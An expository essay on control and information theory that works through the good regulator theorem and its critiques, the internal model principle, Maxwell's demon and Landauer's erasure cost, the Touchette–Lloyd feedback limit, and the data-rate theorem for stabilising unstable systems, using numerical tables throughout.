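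The argument for Taylor's view is that the output matches the disturbance far too closely for chance. If the sensor is the only link from the disturbance to the output, the information must have passed through the sensor. Otherwise, the heater would have supplied exactly 4 degrees by luck.

We can compare the two claims using the draught that changes in 1% of minutes. The uncertainty about whether it is blowing is 1 bit.

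| What the observer has | Information about whether the draught is blowing |
|---|---|
| The present error only | 0.01 bits |
| The heater's present setting only | 0.92 bits |
| All the errors so far, the starting setting and the rule | 1 bit |

The error is zero in 99 minutes out of 100, and a zero is equally likely whether the draught is on or off. Powers's side is therefore nearly right about a single reading. But Taylor's side is right about the signal over time, because the setting gets its information only from the errors and is still right 99% of the time, like the symbols on Shannon's telegraph line.

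For the proportional thermostat, even a single reading of the error reveals the disturbance. With a gain of 9, an error of 0.4 degrees can only come from a 4-degree disturbance. It is therefore false, as a general statement, that the perceptual signal carries no information about the disturbance. Powers's theory requires only the correct claim that a control system does not need to measure the disturbance separately. Information theory adds little when the disturbance is known and the engineer only wants to predict the temperature. It is more useful for finding what no design could achieve, as in the lower limits for the changing draught.

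In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) treat statements about what a regulator believes as interpretations that an observer can make if the regulator's behaviour fits them. The claim that a heater's setting is "about" a draught can be read this way. If a thermostat keeps its bath within 1 degree of the target, an observer can interpret a setting of 3 as a belief that the draught would cool the water by between 2 and 4 degrees.

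## The good regulator theorem: whether a regulator must model its system

An observer can choose to treat a heater's setting as a belief about the draught. Conant and Ashby made the much stronger claim, in the title of their 1970 paper, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They expected the result to matter to engineers and physiologists. An engineer planning airport traffic control often starts by modelling the flow of aircraft, and may worry that the work will be useless. A physiologist may suspect that the brain builds models of its surroundings, but be unable to show that it has to.

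*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) reports that the original paper has more than 1,700 citations. The original proof is correct in outline, but it establishes much less than the paper's title states.

### What "good" and "model" mean

Conant and Ashby considered three measures of a regulator's success. The first is whether the outcome belongs to a set of good outcomes, as when a hunter shooting at a pheasant either hits it or misses. The second, for outcomes on a scale, is whether the typical error is small. They chose the third, the entropy of the outcome, H(E), because it also works when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. By this measure, the best regulator is the one that minimizes H(E).

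Conant and Ashby found "model" harder to define. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model. So is a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and perhaps an underground map on which only the connections are right. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and admitted that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim true. They chose to count a regulator as a model if its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping", meaning that the regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system.

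### The proof

The system is in one of several states S, with known probabilities. The regulator makes a response R, which may depend on the state and may be partly random. The state and the response together determine the outcome E. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that in one particular state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome *a*, and sometimes one that leads to *c*.
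2. By changing how often it makes each response, the regulator can move probability from one outcome to the other.
3. Moving probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one lowers the entropy.
4. So the regulator in step 1 was not the best possible. In any given state, a best regulator always produces the same outcome.
5. Several responses may produce that outcome. The regulator can keep one and drop the rest without changing the entropy.
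6. At least one of the best regulators therefore makes a single fixed response to each state.

Step 3 follows from the formula for entropy. If the two outcomes have probabilities p and q, with p at least as large as q, and we move an amount δ from q to p, the entropy changes at the rate

dH/dδ = log₂[(q − δ)/(p + δ)]

This is negative because the fraction is less than 1.

Harwood illustrates the proof with a table like those in Ashby's game. The three states are equally likely.

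| State | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | b |
| 2 | b | a | a |
| 3 | c | b | a |

Suppose R answers state 2 with β and state 3 with γ, which both give *a*. In state 1, R chooses at random between α and β.

| Chance of α in state 1 | Overall chance of *a* | Overall chance of *c* | H(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.92 bits |
| 50% | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.65 bits |
| 75% | 11/12 | 1/12 | 0.41 bits |
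| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |

The best regulator always plays α in state 1. In state 2, R could also toss a coin between β and γ, since both give *a*. The entropy would still be zero, but Conant and Ashby would call this regulator "unnecessarily complex".

### What the title leaves out

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that the coin-tossing regulator is as successful as the others and is not a model in their sense. The theorem therefore covers only the simplest of the best regulators. It doesn't apply to regulators that fall short of the best, such as a thermostat that removes nine-tenths of an error, even if they are good by ordinary standards.

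In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of goal-directed agents, points out that the proof tacitly assumes the regulator can see the system's full state, because it lets the regulator choose a separate response for every state. If R's sensor could not distinguish states 1 and 3 in Harwood's table, R would have to give both the same response. No column has the same letter in those two rows, so at least 0.92 bits of uncertainty would remain.

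The definition of a model is also very broad. In the next table, state 1 has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, so the uncertainty about the state is 1.5 bits.

| State | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a | c |
| 3 | a | d |

R's best policy is to play α every time. For example, α might mean keeping the lid on a well-insulated bath, and β taking it off. The outcome is then always *a*, with zero entropy. R's response carries no information about the state, so I(S;R) = 0, but it still counts as a model because it is a mapping from states to responses. Harwood does not think it sensible to call such a regulator a model, and the lack of information is a good reason to agree with him. Wentworth objects that, at the opposite extreme, a simple device that only passes on the state it receives also counts as a model, however complicated the system.

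Some writers still take the theorem to require a close match between regulator and system. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes good regulators as having a one-to-one relationship with the system. But the proof requires only that the regulator have one response to each state of the system, and that response may be the same for every state.

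### When the best regulator floods the field

Measuring regulation by entropy causes a separate problem, because a predictable outcome can still be bad. A reader of Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that cleans them will sometimes fail, so the outcome is uncertain. If it does nothing, the streets are reliably full of rubbish, so the entropy is lower.

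For example, a sluice-keeper looks after a field that stays dry on 30% of days and floods on 50%, whatever he does. On the remaining 20%, he can decide. If he keeps the field dry whenever he can, it floods on half of all days, and the entropy of the outcome is 1 bit. If he floods it whenever he can, it floods on 70% of days and the entropy is only 0.88 bits, so flooding is the better policy by Conant and Ashby's measure.

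The example also shows that changing the probabilities of the states can change the best regulator, though Harwood says it never does. His claim is true of his own table, where R can get *a* in every state. But if the field stayed dry on 50% of days and flooded on 30% regardless of the keeper, the keeper's best policy would be to keep it dry whenever he could. Conant and Ashby wrote that the mapping would have to change if the probabilities did.

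Another reader replied that a "good" regulator in the paper is one that keeps the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby said so openly. Wentworth gave a different defence of entropy, in which one attaches a list of coin tosses to each outcome, with more tosses for worse outcomes, and minimises the combined entropy of outcome and tosses. Suppose a flood adds five tosses and a dry day none. Keeping the field dry when possible then gives 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 bits, while flooding it gives 0.88 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.4 bits, so the keeper should now keep it dry. The penalty has to be large enough, because the total still includes the uncertainty about whether the field floods. With a penalty of half a bit, flooding would still give a slightly lower total. Wentworth also conceded that the original proof does not work with this construction, because the coin tosses make the outcome partly random.

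### Regulators that see only part of the system

Wentworth's first repair drops the assumption that the regulator observes the state S completely. The regulator instead receives a reading X, which may leave it uncertain about S, and chooses the response with the highest expected utility, or best average result. The best response then depends only on the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each state given the reading. If two different readings both imply a 70% chance of a draught, and nothing else differs, the regulator has no reason to respond to them differently.

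Wentworth was not sure whether the same result held for entropy, where the best response in one case can depend on what the regulator does in others. Harwood's follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves that it does. Any regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy, without unnecessary variation, behaves as if it worked out the posterior distribution and then discarded the reading. Harwood stresses that this describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A device with a fixed list of readings and responses could behave the same way without working out any probabilities.

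A reader of the follow-up complained that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling or learning anything, and asked for a practical example where the theorem applies. He noted that the set-up ignores time and gives the regulator no information about the outcome. Harwood answered that the set-up was a toy model, probably useless for most practical control, and that he was interested in the theory of agents. The set-up can represent a process that starts afresh at every step, but not a thermostat that accumulates its errors.

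### When a memory must contain a model

Wentworth's second repair does say something about the inside of a regulator. The regulator receives a reading X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the task, and it has to choose its response from M and Y alone. Wentworth gives four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
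- Its information arrives in at least two stages, so it has to store some of it.
- It stores as little information as the best decisions allow.
- The possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different posterior distributions, at least one task calls for different responses.

Suppose a technician inspects a laboratory in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague who will run an experiment there in the afternoon. The laboratory is equally likely to have no draught, a weak one or a strong one. If every possible experiment depends only on whether there is a draught, the technician need only write "yes" or "no", which takes 0.92 bits. If some experiments would work in a weak draught but not a strong one, the technician must distinguish all three cases, which takes 1.58 bits.

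If the technician is himself uncertain, the note may have to record probabilities. Suppose a precaution costs £75 and prevents a £100 loss if a draught comes. It is worth taking if the chance of a draught is 80%, but not if it is 70%, so the note has to distinguish the two probabilities if the colleague might face this decision. With enough possible tasks, the note has to distinguish every pair of posterior distributions. Since it also contains nothing superfluous, it must correspond exactly to the posterior distribution, though the technician may write it in any code.

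This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a model, because the memory represents the state of something else and serves purposes that were unknown when it was made. But a real regulator may not meet these conditions. It may make decisions that are merely adequate, store more than it needs, or face only a few tasks. Wentworth's proof does not show how much of the posterior distribution its memory must keep in those cases.

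### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a related result that does take account of time. In 1976, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham published the internal model principle, which states that a controller that reduces the error to exactly zero despite a lasting disturbance must contain something that can generate the disturbance's pattern. Wonham (2018) asked whether perfect tracking requires error feedback and an internal model in a very wide class of regulators, including nonlinear ones.

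The thermostat that accumulates its errors can cancel a steady draught because its setting stays constant when the error is zero. It cannot cancel a draught that cools the bath by 4 degrees in odd minutes and not at all in even ones. The next table compares it with a thermostat that keeps separate settings for odd and even minutes. Each thermostat adds the full error, which is positive when the bath is too cold, to the setting it has just used.

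| Minute | Cooling by the draught | One setting: heating | One setting: error | Two settings: heating | Two settings: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The thermostat with one setting is always a minute behind the draught. The other thermostat makes one error, then alternates its heating between 4 and 0 in step with the draught, without further information from the thermometer. It can do this because it has an alternating pattern of its own. For the same reason, a controller that cancels a daily cycle perfectly needs some process of its own that repeats every day.

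Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one general version of the result:

1. The environment follows its own course, and the controller can fully observe the plant, which is the thing it regulates.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. Once it is there, the controller runs in open loop.
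4. Each state of the environment then goes with exactly one state of the whole system.

They define a model as a simplified version of a system that keeps in step with it. Each state of the system corresponds to a state of the model, and every state of the model corresponds to at least one state of the system. Moving the system forward one step and then finding the corresponding model state gives the same result as finding the corresponding model state first and then moving the model forward one step. In the example, the thermostat's switch between odd and even minutes keeps in step with the draught in this way.

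The first three assumptions imply that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself. The usual conclusion, that the controller models its environment, also needs the fourth assumption, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify. They consider the third strong as well. If random draughts keep disturbing a bath that has to stay within a degree of its target, the thermostat must keep responding to the thermometer, so this form of the principle does not apply to it.

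They also prove that such a model can always be interpreted as a set of beliefs about the system's possible states, which change consistently over time. These beliefs are very limited, because an open-loop controller does not use new observations.

### Beliefs for every regulator

Virgo and colleagues drop most of these assumptions. They wanted to explain why many of the simple simulated creatures and robots built by artificial life researchers performed tasks without any apparent model. Their regulator need not be optimal, and it may sense only part of the environment. They require only that some set of acceptable combined states of regulator and environment exists which the two never leave once they are in it. Their proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

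From this set they derive the regulator's beliefs. A regulator in a given state "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that state in the set. For example, when the thermostat that has to keep its bath within 1 degree of the target is set to 3, it "believes" that the draught is between 2 and 4. Suppose the draught is constant and cools the bath by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 4, and the thermostat adds the full error to its setting each minute. If the thermometer shows that the bath is 1 degree too cold, only a draught of 4 fits the reading. The thermostat changes its setting to 4, for which the acceptable draughts are 3 and 4.

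A perfect reasoner would have concluded that the draught was exactly 4. Virgo and colleagues allow the regulator to forget information, as long as it never rules out a possibility that its observations leave open. The new belief is therefore consistent, though less precise than it could be.

The general proof uses the same reasoning. If the combined system never leaves the set, the environment's new state must be among those the set pairs with the regulator's new state. So the updated belief always includes the environment's actual state, if the first belief did. Since every state in the set is acceptable, the regulator also always "believes" that its goal is satisfied.

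The observer has some freedom in choosing the set. After the first correction, the thermostat's setting always equals the draught. An observer who considers only this settled condition can interpret a setting of 3 as the belief that the draught is exactly 3. Both interpretations fit the same thermostat, so neither belief is simply a fact about its mechanism.

The theorem covers every regulator in this sense, but some of the models are trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it the belief that the door is in an acceptable position, but that belief never changes. A detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects has beliefs that depend on what he finds out. Virgo and colleagues do not offer a measure of how trivial a model is, though they think much more could be said about it. They reject Conant and Ashby's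 conclusion that a designer must begin by building a model, since a person can make a doorstop without first modelling the door.

### Which states a regulator must tell apart

The most useful part of Conant and Ashby's work for the argument that control requires communication is the mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses. The law of requisite variety limits how far a regulator can reduce uncertainty with a given amount of information, and the mapping shows which distinctions that information must contain. To produce the same outcome in two states that need different responses, a regulator must be able to tell them apart.

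In Harwood's table, γ produces *a* in both state 2 and state 3, so R can get *a* every time by playing α in state 1 and γ otherwise. This takes 0.92 bits of information about the state, while a regulator that gives each state its own response uses 1.58 bits. Both regulators count as "simplest" under Conant and Ashby's definition, which excludes unnecessary randomness but allows unnecessary distinctions between states. Regulating the lidded bath takes zero bits.

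The mapping does not determine how a regulator makes these distinctions. One device might work out the state from its sensors and then look up the response. Another might have wires directly from sensors to motors, with no part that corresponds to the state. If they respond identically, the theorem applies to both. Conant and Ashby accepted that a model might develop as a regulator improved, without anyone building it explicitly. By that standard, a regulator that found the right response to each state by random search would also have made a model.

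Conant and Ashby's proof does not support their conclusion that the brain must model its environment, or their claim that this gave neurology a theoretical basis. No animal sees the whole state of its surroundings or regulates its body as well as is theoretically possible, and even a perfect regulator might have no internal picture of what it regulates. Wentworth's memory result gives a better reason to expect one, since animals often have to use what they saw earlier for purposes that arise later. Experiments would have to determine whether a particular brain stores such a picture, and in what form.

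## Maxwell's demon: what one bit of feedback is worth

A regulator that stores its readings has limited memory, so it must eventually erase some of them. Physicists learned why this step matters from a puzzle that James Clerk Maxwell posed in 1871, three years after his paper on governors. He imagined a tiny being that sorts molecules by their speed. Using only information, this "demon" seems able to break the second law of thermodynamics, which states that the thermodynamic entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. The solution is that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. A closely related theorem limits how much entropy a controller can remove with each bit it reads.

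### The demons at the doors

In the second chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener describes a container of gas at the same temperature throughout. Two doors lead through tubes to the two ends of a heat engine, a machine that turns a difference in temperature into work. A demon at one door lets through only fast molecules, and a demon at the other only slow ones. One end of the engine becomes hot and the other cold, so the engine can run on the gas's heat even though the gas started at a single temperature. Wiener compares this with a crowd milling around two subway turnstiles. If one lets out only people who are running and the other only people who are walking slowly, the runners can drive a treadmill in the passage between them.

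The demons only open and close the doors at the right moments, without pushing the molecules. To do this, they need information about each molecule as it approaches. In nineteenth-century physics, getting this information seemed to require no physical resources. Wiener objected that a demon needs light to see by, and that the light must strike a molecule to show where it is. If the light has the same temperature as the gas, it reaches the demon equally from every direction and reveals nothing.

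A demon can therefore see only by light that is out of equilibrium with the gas, and collisions between the light and the molecules gradually bring the two into equilibrium. The demon can lower the gas's entropy for a time, but it can continue only if new light arrives from outside. Wiener pointed out that the Earth receives such light, because the Sun is at thousands of degrees and the matter around us is at 50 or 60 degrees Fahrenheit. He added that light comes in packets, or quanta, so sending information always takes some energy. But the amount is small, and a growing tree can lower entropy enormously in one place with a moderate supply of energy.

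### The cost of forgetting

Wiener attributed the offsetting increase in entropy to gathering the information, but later physicists found a more general source in erasing it. Their argument is easiest to follow in an engine that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1929. It consists of a single molecule in a box, and the surroundings keep the box at a constant temperature.

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
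2. It finds out which half contains the molecule, which gives it 1 bit of information.
3. It attaches a weight to the partition, so that the molecule pushes the partition towards the empty half and lifts the weight.
4. The molecule replaces the energy it loses with heat from the surroundings.
5. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the demon takes it out, and the molecule may again be anywhere.

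The engine can do at most kT ln 2 of work with its one bit of information, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At 20 °C this is about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The box is back in its original condition, but the demon's memory still holds "left" or "right". In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. His colleague Charles Bennett used this principle to solve Maxwell's puzzle, as Cao and Feito (2012) recount in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*. The demon has to erase the old record before it can start again, and the erasure takes at least as much energy as the engine has gained.

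Bennett also argued that measurement requires no minimum amount of energy. Wiener's objection therefore holds for a demon that sees by light, but not for every demon. The physicists Takahiro Sagawa and Masahito Ueda later found that the minimum applies to measurement and erasure together, and that the division between them depends on the kind of memory.

The physicist Wojciech Zurek showed that the demon can save energy by compressing its record before erasing it. If 99 entries in every 100 are the same, each carries only 0.081 bits on average, the same figure as for the elevator that is late on 1% of calls. A record of 1,000 independent entries then compresses to about 81 bits, and the demon needs only enough energy to erase those 81.

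### The most that a reading can add

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared a feedback controller with Maxwell's demon, since both get information about a system and use it to lower the system's entropy. They proved a limit that applies to both. Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ its state afterwards, and M the controller's reading. Then

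ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;M)

- ΔH(closed) is H(X) − H(X′), the entropy that the controller removes when it uses its reading.
- ΔH(open) is the most entropy that any one of its actions could remove without a reading.
- I(X;M) is the mutual information, the number of bits that the reading gives about the state.

Each bit of information is thus worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. The fuller paper, Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), contains a short proof:

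1. After a particular reading, the controller takes one action. It is now in the same position as an open-loop controller that faces only the states the reading leaves possible.
2. The action can remove at most ΔH(open) from the uncertainty that remains. Averaging over all readings gives H(X′|M) ≥ H(X|M) − ΔH(open).
3. Someone who doesn't have the reading is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′|M).
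4. Therefore H(X′) ≥ H(X|M) − ΔH(open). Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the theorem.

Step 2 has the same form as Ashby's condition for a system that absorbs K bits by itself, with ΔH(open) in place of K. Ashby left K for the engineer to estimate, but here the list of available actions determines ΔH(open), so nobody can adjust it after seeing the result.

Calculating ΔH(open) requires considering every possible starting distribution, not only the actual one. The 2000 paper did not specify this, but the fuller version does. To see why it matters, suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four pockets and the controller can pull one of two levers.

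| Ball's pocket | After lever A | After lever B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

Without a reading, either lever leaves the ball in pocket 0 half the time and in each of two other pockets a quarter of the time, so the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.5. If a one-bit reading shows whether the ball is in the lower or upper pair of pockets, the controller can send it to pocket 0 every time and remove all 2 bits. The reading therefore lets the controller remove 1.5 more bits. This is within the limit because ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without a reading, over all starting distributions. If the ball had started in pocket 0 or 1 with equal chances, lever A would have removed 1 bit without a reading. ΔH(open) is therefore 1 bit, and the limit is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the controller reaches.

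### Setting a random bit to 0

Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the theorem with a system that has two states, 0 and 1. The controller's goal is to set the bit to 0, and it can either leave the bit alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, neither action reduces the uncertainty without a reading, so ΔH(open) is zero. With a reading, the controller flips the bit when it reads 1. The table gives results for readings of different quality and for bits that are more likely to start at 0.

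| Chance that the bit starts at 1 | Wrong readings | Entropy before | Information in the reading | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 50% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 20% | 10% | 0.72 bits | 0.36 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 5% | 10% | 0.29 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.47 bits |

In the first three rows the controller removes as much entropy as the reading allows. In the fourth it removes only 0.25 of a possible 0.36 bits. In the last it adds entropy, even though its reading contains information. If the controller had left the bit alone, it would have been 0 in 95% of cases, but acting on wrong readings reduces this to 90%.

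Touchette and Lloyd show that when every action removes the same amount of entropy, with or without a reading, the controller reaches the limit only if I(X′;M) = 0. This means the final state carries no information about the reading, much as the temperature of Ashby's good water-bath carries no information about the weather. In the fourth row, the final state still carries some information about the reading. A reading of 0 is right 97% of the time and a reading of 1 only 69%, so anyone who sees the reading can tell how far to trust the final bit.

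A controller may also waste information by treating a noisy measurement as if it were exact. Suppose that a bath's temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and that the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. If both follow the normal distribution, a reading carries 1.16 bits about the temperature. A heater that cancels the entire measured deviation leaves the bath off target by the thermometer's error. The standard deviation is then 1 degree, so the heater has removed 1 bit of uncertainty. If it cancels only four-fifths of the measured deviation, the standard deviation falls to 0.89 degrees and the heater removes all 1.16 bits.

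Repeated readings are worth less than the sum of their separate values. In *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems*, Cao and Feito (2008) calculated the effect of a series of control actions and found that only new information reduces the entropy. If a controller takes two independent readings of an evenly balanced bit, each wrong 10% of the time, the second adds 0.21 bits to the 0.53 from the first. A controller that can only flip the bit gains nothing from these 0.21 bits. It has to guess when the readings disagree, so overall it still ends up with the wrong bit 10% of the time, as it would with one reading.

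The same quantities determine how much work a demon can get from an imperfect reading. The review *Colloquium: Quantum information processing with ensembles of identical particles* (2026) gives the general limit for a cyclic engine as kT times the mutual information in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

 For Szilard's engine, a reading that is wrong 10% of the time is therefore worth 0.37 kT instead of 0.69 kT.

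To get this much, the demon must not trust its reading completely. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) points out that if the demon attaches the weight to the wrong side, the partition moves against the molecule and the engine loses energy instead of just gaining none. The demon does best to stop the partition when the side indicated by the reading fills 90% of the box. It then gains kT ln 1.8 nine times out of ten and loses kT ln 5 the other time, for an average gain of 0.37 kT.

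The percentage of correct readings does not determine how much work the demon can extract, just as it did not determine how much information Shannon's telegraph line carried. *Thermodynamic Value of XOR-Game-Induced Side Information in a Szilard Engine* (2026) covers the general case, and two sensors illustrate it. One is wrong a quarter of the time, whichever side the molecule is on. The other always reports "right" when the molecule is on the right, but also reports "right" half the time when it is on the left. Both are correct 75% of the time, yet the first supplies 0.19 bits and the second 0.31, because the second is always correct when it reports "left".

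### Erasing without looking

The controller in the random-bit example needs a reading because its two actions, leaving the bit alone and flipping it, both keep the starting states distinct. An action that turns both 0 and 1 into 0 needs no reading. Suppose a marble lies in one of two hollows in a tray. Tilting the tray to the left and letting the marble settle puts it in the left hollow, wherever it started. This removes the whole bit of uncertainty (ΔH(open) = 1 bit) without any measurement (I(X;M) = 0). Even a controller that acts therefore does not always need feedback.

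However, this reset merges two possible states into one, so by Landauer's principle it must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. In the tray, friction releases far more than this minimum when it stops the marble.

The demon's memory is also a bit that has to return to 0. If the demon has a copy of the record, it can look at the copy and flip the memory if it holds a 1, which requires no minimum amount of work. But the copy still holds the bit, so the demon has only postponed the work of erasing it.

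### A particle on a spiral staircase

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) reported the first laboratory version of Szilard's demon. Their particle was a pair of polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, in a liquid. A linker molecule pinned it to a glass plate at one point, so it could only rotate, and random impacts from the liquid's molecules kept it moving. Electric fields made the particle's energy vary with its angle, like height on a spiral staircase. Barriers of about 3 kT separated the steps, and a full turn upwards raised the energy by about 1.1 kT. Without feedback, the particle jumped down more often than up, so it gradually descended.

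A camera measured the particle's angle at the start of each 44-millisecond cycle. A computer switched the electric field, so that hills and valleys changed places, only if the angle was in a chosen region. The particle reached this region by a chance movement in the right direction, and the switch made it likely to settle on the next step up instead of slipping back.

The particle climbed when the delay between measurement and switch was shortest, at 1.1 milliseconds. With long delays it went down, because by the time of the switch it had left the region where the camera had found it.

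At the shortest delay, the camera found the particle in the chosen region in 5.9% of cycles, so a reading carried 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. On average, the particle's free energy (the energy available for work) rose by 0.062 kT more per cycle than the work that the switching did on it. The second law allows no such average gain without feedback, but the limit with feedback is 0.22 kT, so the experiment converted 28% of the information into energy.

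The experiment did not violate the second law, because the camera and computer that acted as the demon used far more energy than the particle gained. Toyabe and colleagues suggested that information could carry energy to tiny machines that engineers cannot drive directly.

Later experiments have aimed for more power and higher efficiency, according to *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025). *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025) describes an engine with many particles in a box with walls made of light. When a measurement shows that a strip beside one wall is empty, the wall can move inwards without doing work, because no particle pushes back. The compressed particles can then do mechanical work as they expand.

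A wide strip gives more compression but is seldom empty. In the simplest case, where the particles do not interact, a strip that is empty with probability p yields −kT ln p when empty, or −kT p ln p per measurement on average. This average is greatest when p is 1/e, or about 37%, and the maximum in the experiment was also there.

Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine*, used a single trapped calcium ion and reached an efficiency of 59.1%, against 50% for a comparable conventional cycle. This efficiency is the work as a share of all the energy supplied, so it can't be compared with Toyabe's 28%. Much of that energy came from the measurement itself, since measuring a quantum system can change its energy.

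The feedback was also less direct because reading the ion heated it. The experimenters first collected the measurement statistics, then cooled the ion again and prepared it in the state that each result implied. Their calculations included the energy needed to reset the controller, but they did not actually reset it. A full test of Bennett's solution would require measuring and erasing within the same device.

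None of this has yet produced a useful engine. According to *Photonic Maxwells demon as an energy resource* (2026), demons that measure and control single particles appear to have no real-life applications.

### Two kinds of entropy

In Szilard's box, one bit of uncertainty about the molecule is also 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin of thermodynamic entropy. When H covers the system's microstates, thermodynamic entropy is k times H, with H in nats, as Cao and Feito note. The microstates are all the detailed arrangements of the system's molecules that fit what the physicist knows.

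Most of the uncertainty in control engineering is about quantities such as the position of a gun, not the states of molecules. Feedback reduced the uncertainty about the position of Wiener's cold gun by about 3.5 bits, which is only 3.3 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree in thermodynamic units. If the motor that turns the gun gives off one joule of heat at 20 °C, it adds 0.0034 joules per degree to the entropy of the surroundings, about 10²⁰ times as much.

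A well-controlled machine need not have lower thermodynamic entropy than a poorly controlled one. A gun on target has the same thermodynamic entropy as an identical gun pointing two degrees to the left. Wiener's gun responds more readily when its grease is warm, even though a warm gun has more thermodynamic entropy than a cold one. Thermodynamic entropy can also fall without any control, as when a cup of tea cools on a table and the room's entropy rises by more.

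Touchette and Lloyd's theorem applies to the gun as well as the gas because its proof uses only probabilities. They say it has implications for heat only where thermodynamics connects the entropy in question with energy.

Wiener wrote that feedback produces a "temporary and local reversal of the normal direction of entropy". This is true of the controller's uncertainty about the gun's position and of the thermodynamic entropy of a gas that a demon sorts, but it is false as a general statement about the thermodynamic entropy of machines.

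In a footnote to his preface, he mentions sceptics who doubt that entropy and biological disorganisation are exactly the same thing. He admits that he will have to assess their criticisms sooner or later, but assumes for now that the differences lie in "the systems in which they are observed", not in the nature of the quantities. He also thinks it is too much to expect all writers to agree on a definition of entropy for any system that isn't closed and isolated.

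The sceptics had a good case, because an animal that has just died has almost the same thermodynamic entropy as it had a minute earlier but no longer regulates anything. The footnote also misplaces the difference between the two kinds of entropy, since a single gun has both, one for its direction and one for its molecules. Wiener's own account of Gibbs gives a better answer. If entropy belongs to a set of possible states and the question that picks out that set, then a gunner who asks where the gun is pointing and a physicist who asks how its molecules are arranged are measuring different things.

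## An unstable system on a narrow channel: how many bits per second control needs

Touchette and Lloyd's limit applies to a single action. Each bit a controller reads lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. Some systems keep producing new uncertainty, so their controllers need a steady supply of bits. The data-rate theorem gives the minimum rate.

Suppose a computer balances a stick upright on a cart by moving the cart, and receives measurements of the stick's lean over a slow radio link. If the computer does nothing, a slight lean grows by the same factor in each time step. For a small weight on top of a light stick one metre long, the lean triples about every 0.35 seconds, if we ignore the part of the motion that dies away. Let a be the growth factor per step, and let the link carry R bits per step.

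### Stretching and cutting

1. At the start, the computer knows only that the lean is somewhere within a range one degree wide.
2. The sensor divides this range into 2ᴿ equal parts and sends the number of the part that contains the actual lean.
3. The computer moves the cart to centre that part on the upright position. This shifts the range without narrowing it.
4. During the step, the difference between any two possible leans grows by a factor of a. The new range is therefore a/2ᴿ times as wide as the old one.

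The range shrinks only if 2ᴿ is greater than a, so

R > log₂ a

For a = 3, the minimum is 1.58 bits per step. At one bit per step, the range grows by half each time, and at two bits it shrinks by a quarter.

| Step | Range with 1 bit per step | Range with 2 bits per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00° | 1.00° |
| 1 | 1.50° | 0.75° |
| 2 | 2.25° | 0.56° |
| 3 | 3.38° | 0.42° |
| 4 | 5.06° | 0.32° |
| 5 | 7.59° | 0.24° |

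The link only has to meet the required rate on average. If it alternates between one bit and two, it carries 1.5 bits per step, and the range still grows by an eighth every two steps. If it sends one bit in the first step and two bits in each of the next two, then repeats, it carries 1.67 bits per step, and the range shrinks by about 16% every three steps.

A cleverer code cannot get round the limit. In t steps the computer can receive at most 2ᴿᵗ different messages, so it can make at most that many different series of movements. For any one series, the starting leans that finish within a range of width w must have started within a range of width w/aᵗ. If the starting range has width L, covering all of it requires

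w ≥ L(a/2ᴿ)ᵗ

This is the same reasoning as Ashby's count of rows and columns, except that the number of rows grows by a factor of a at every step.

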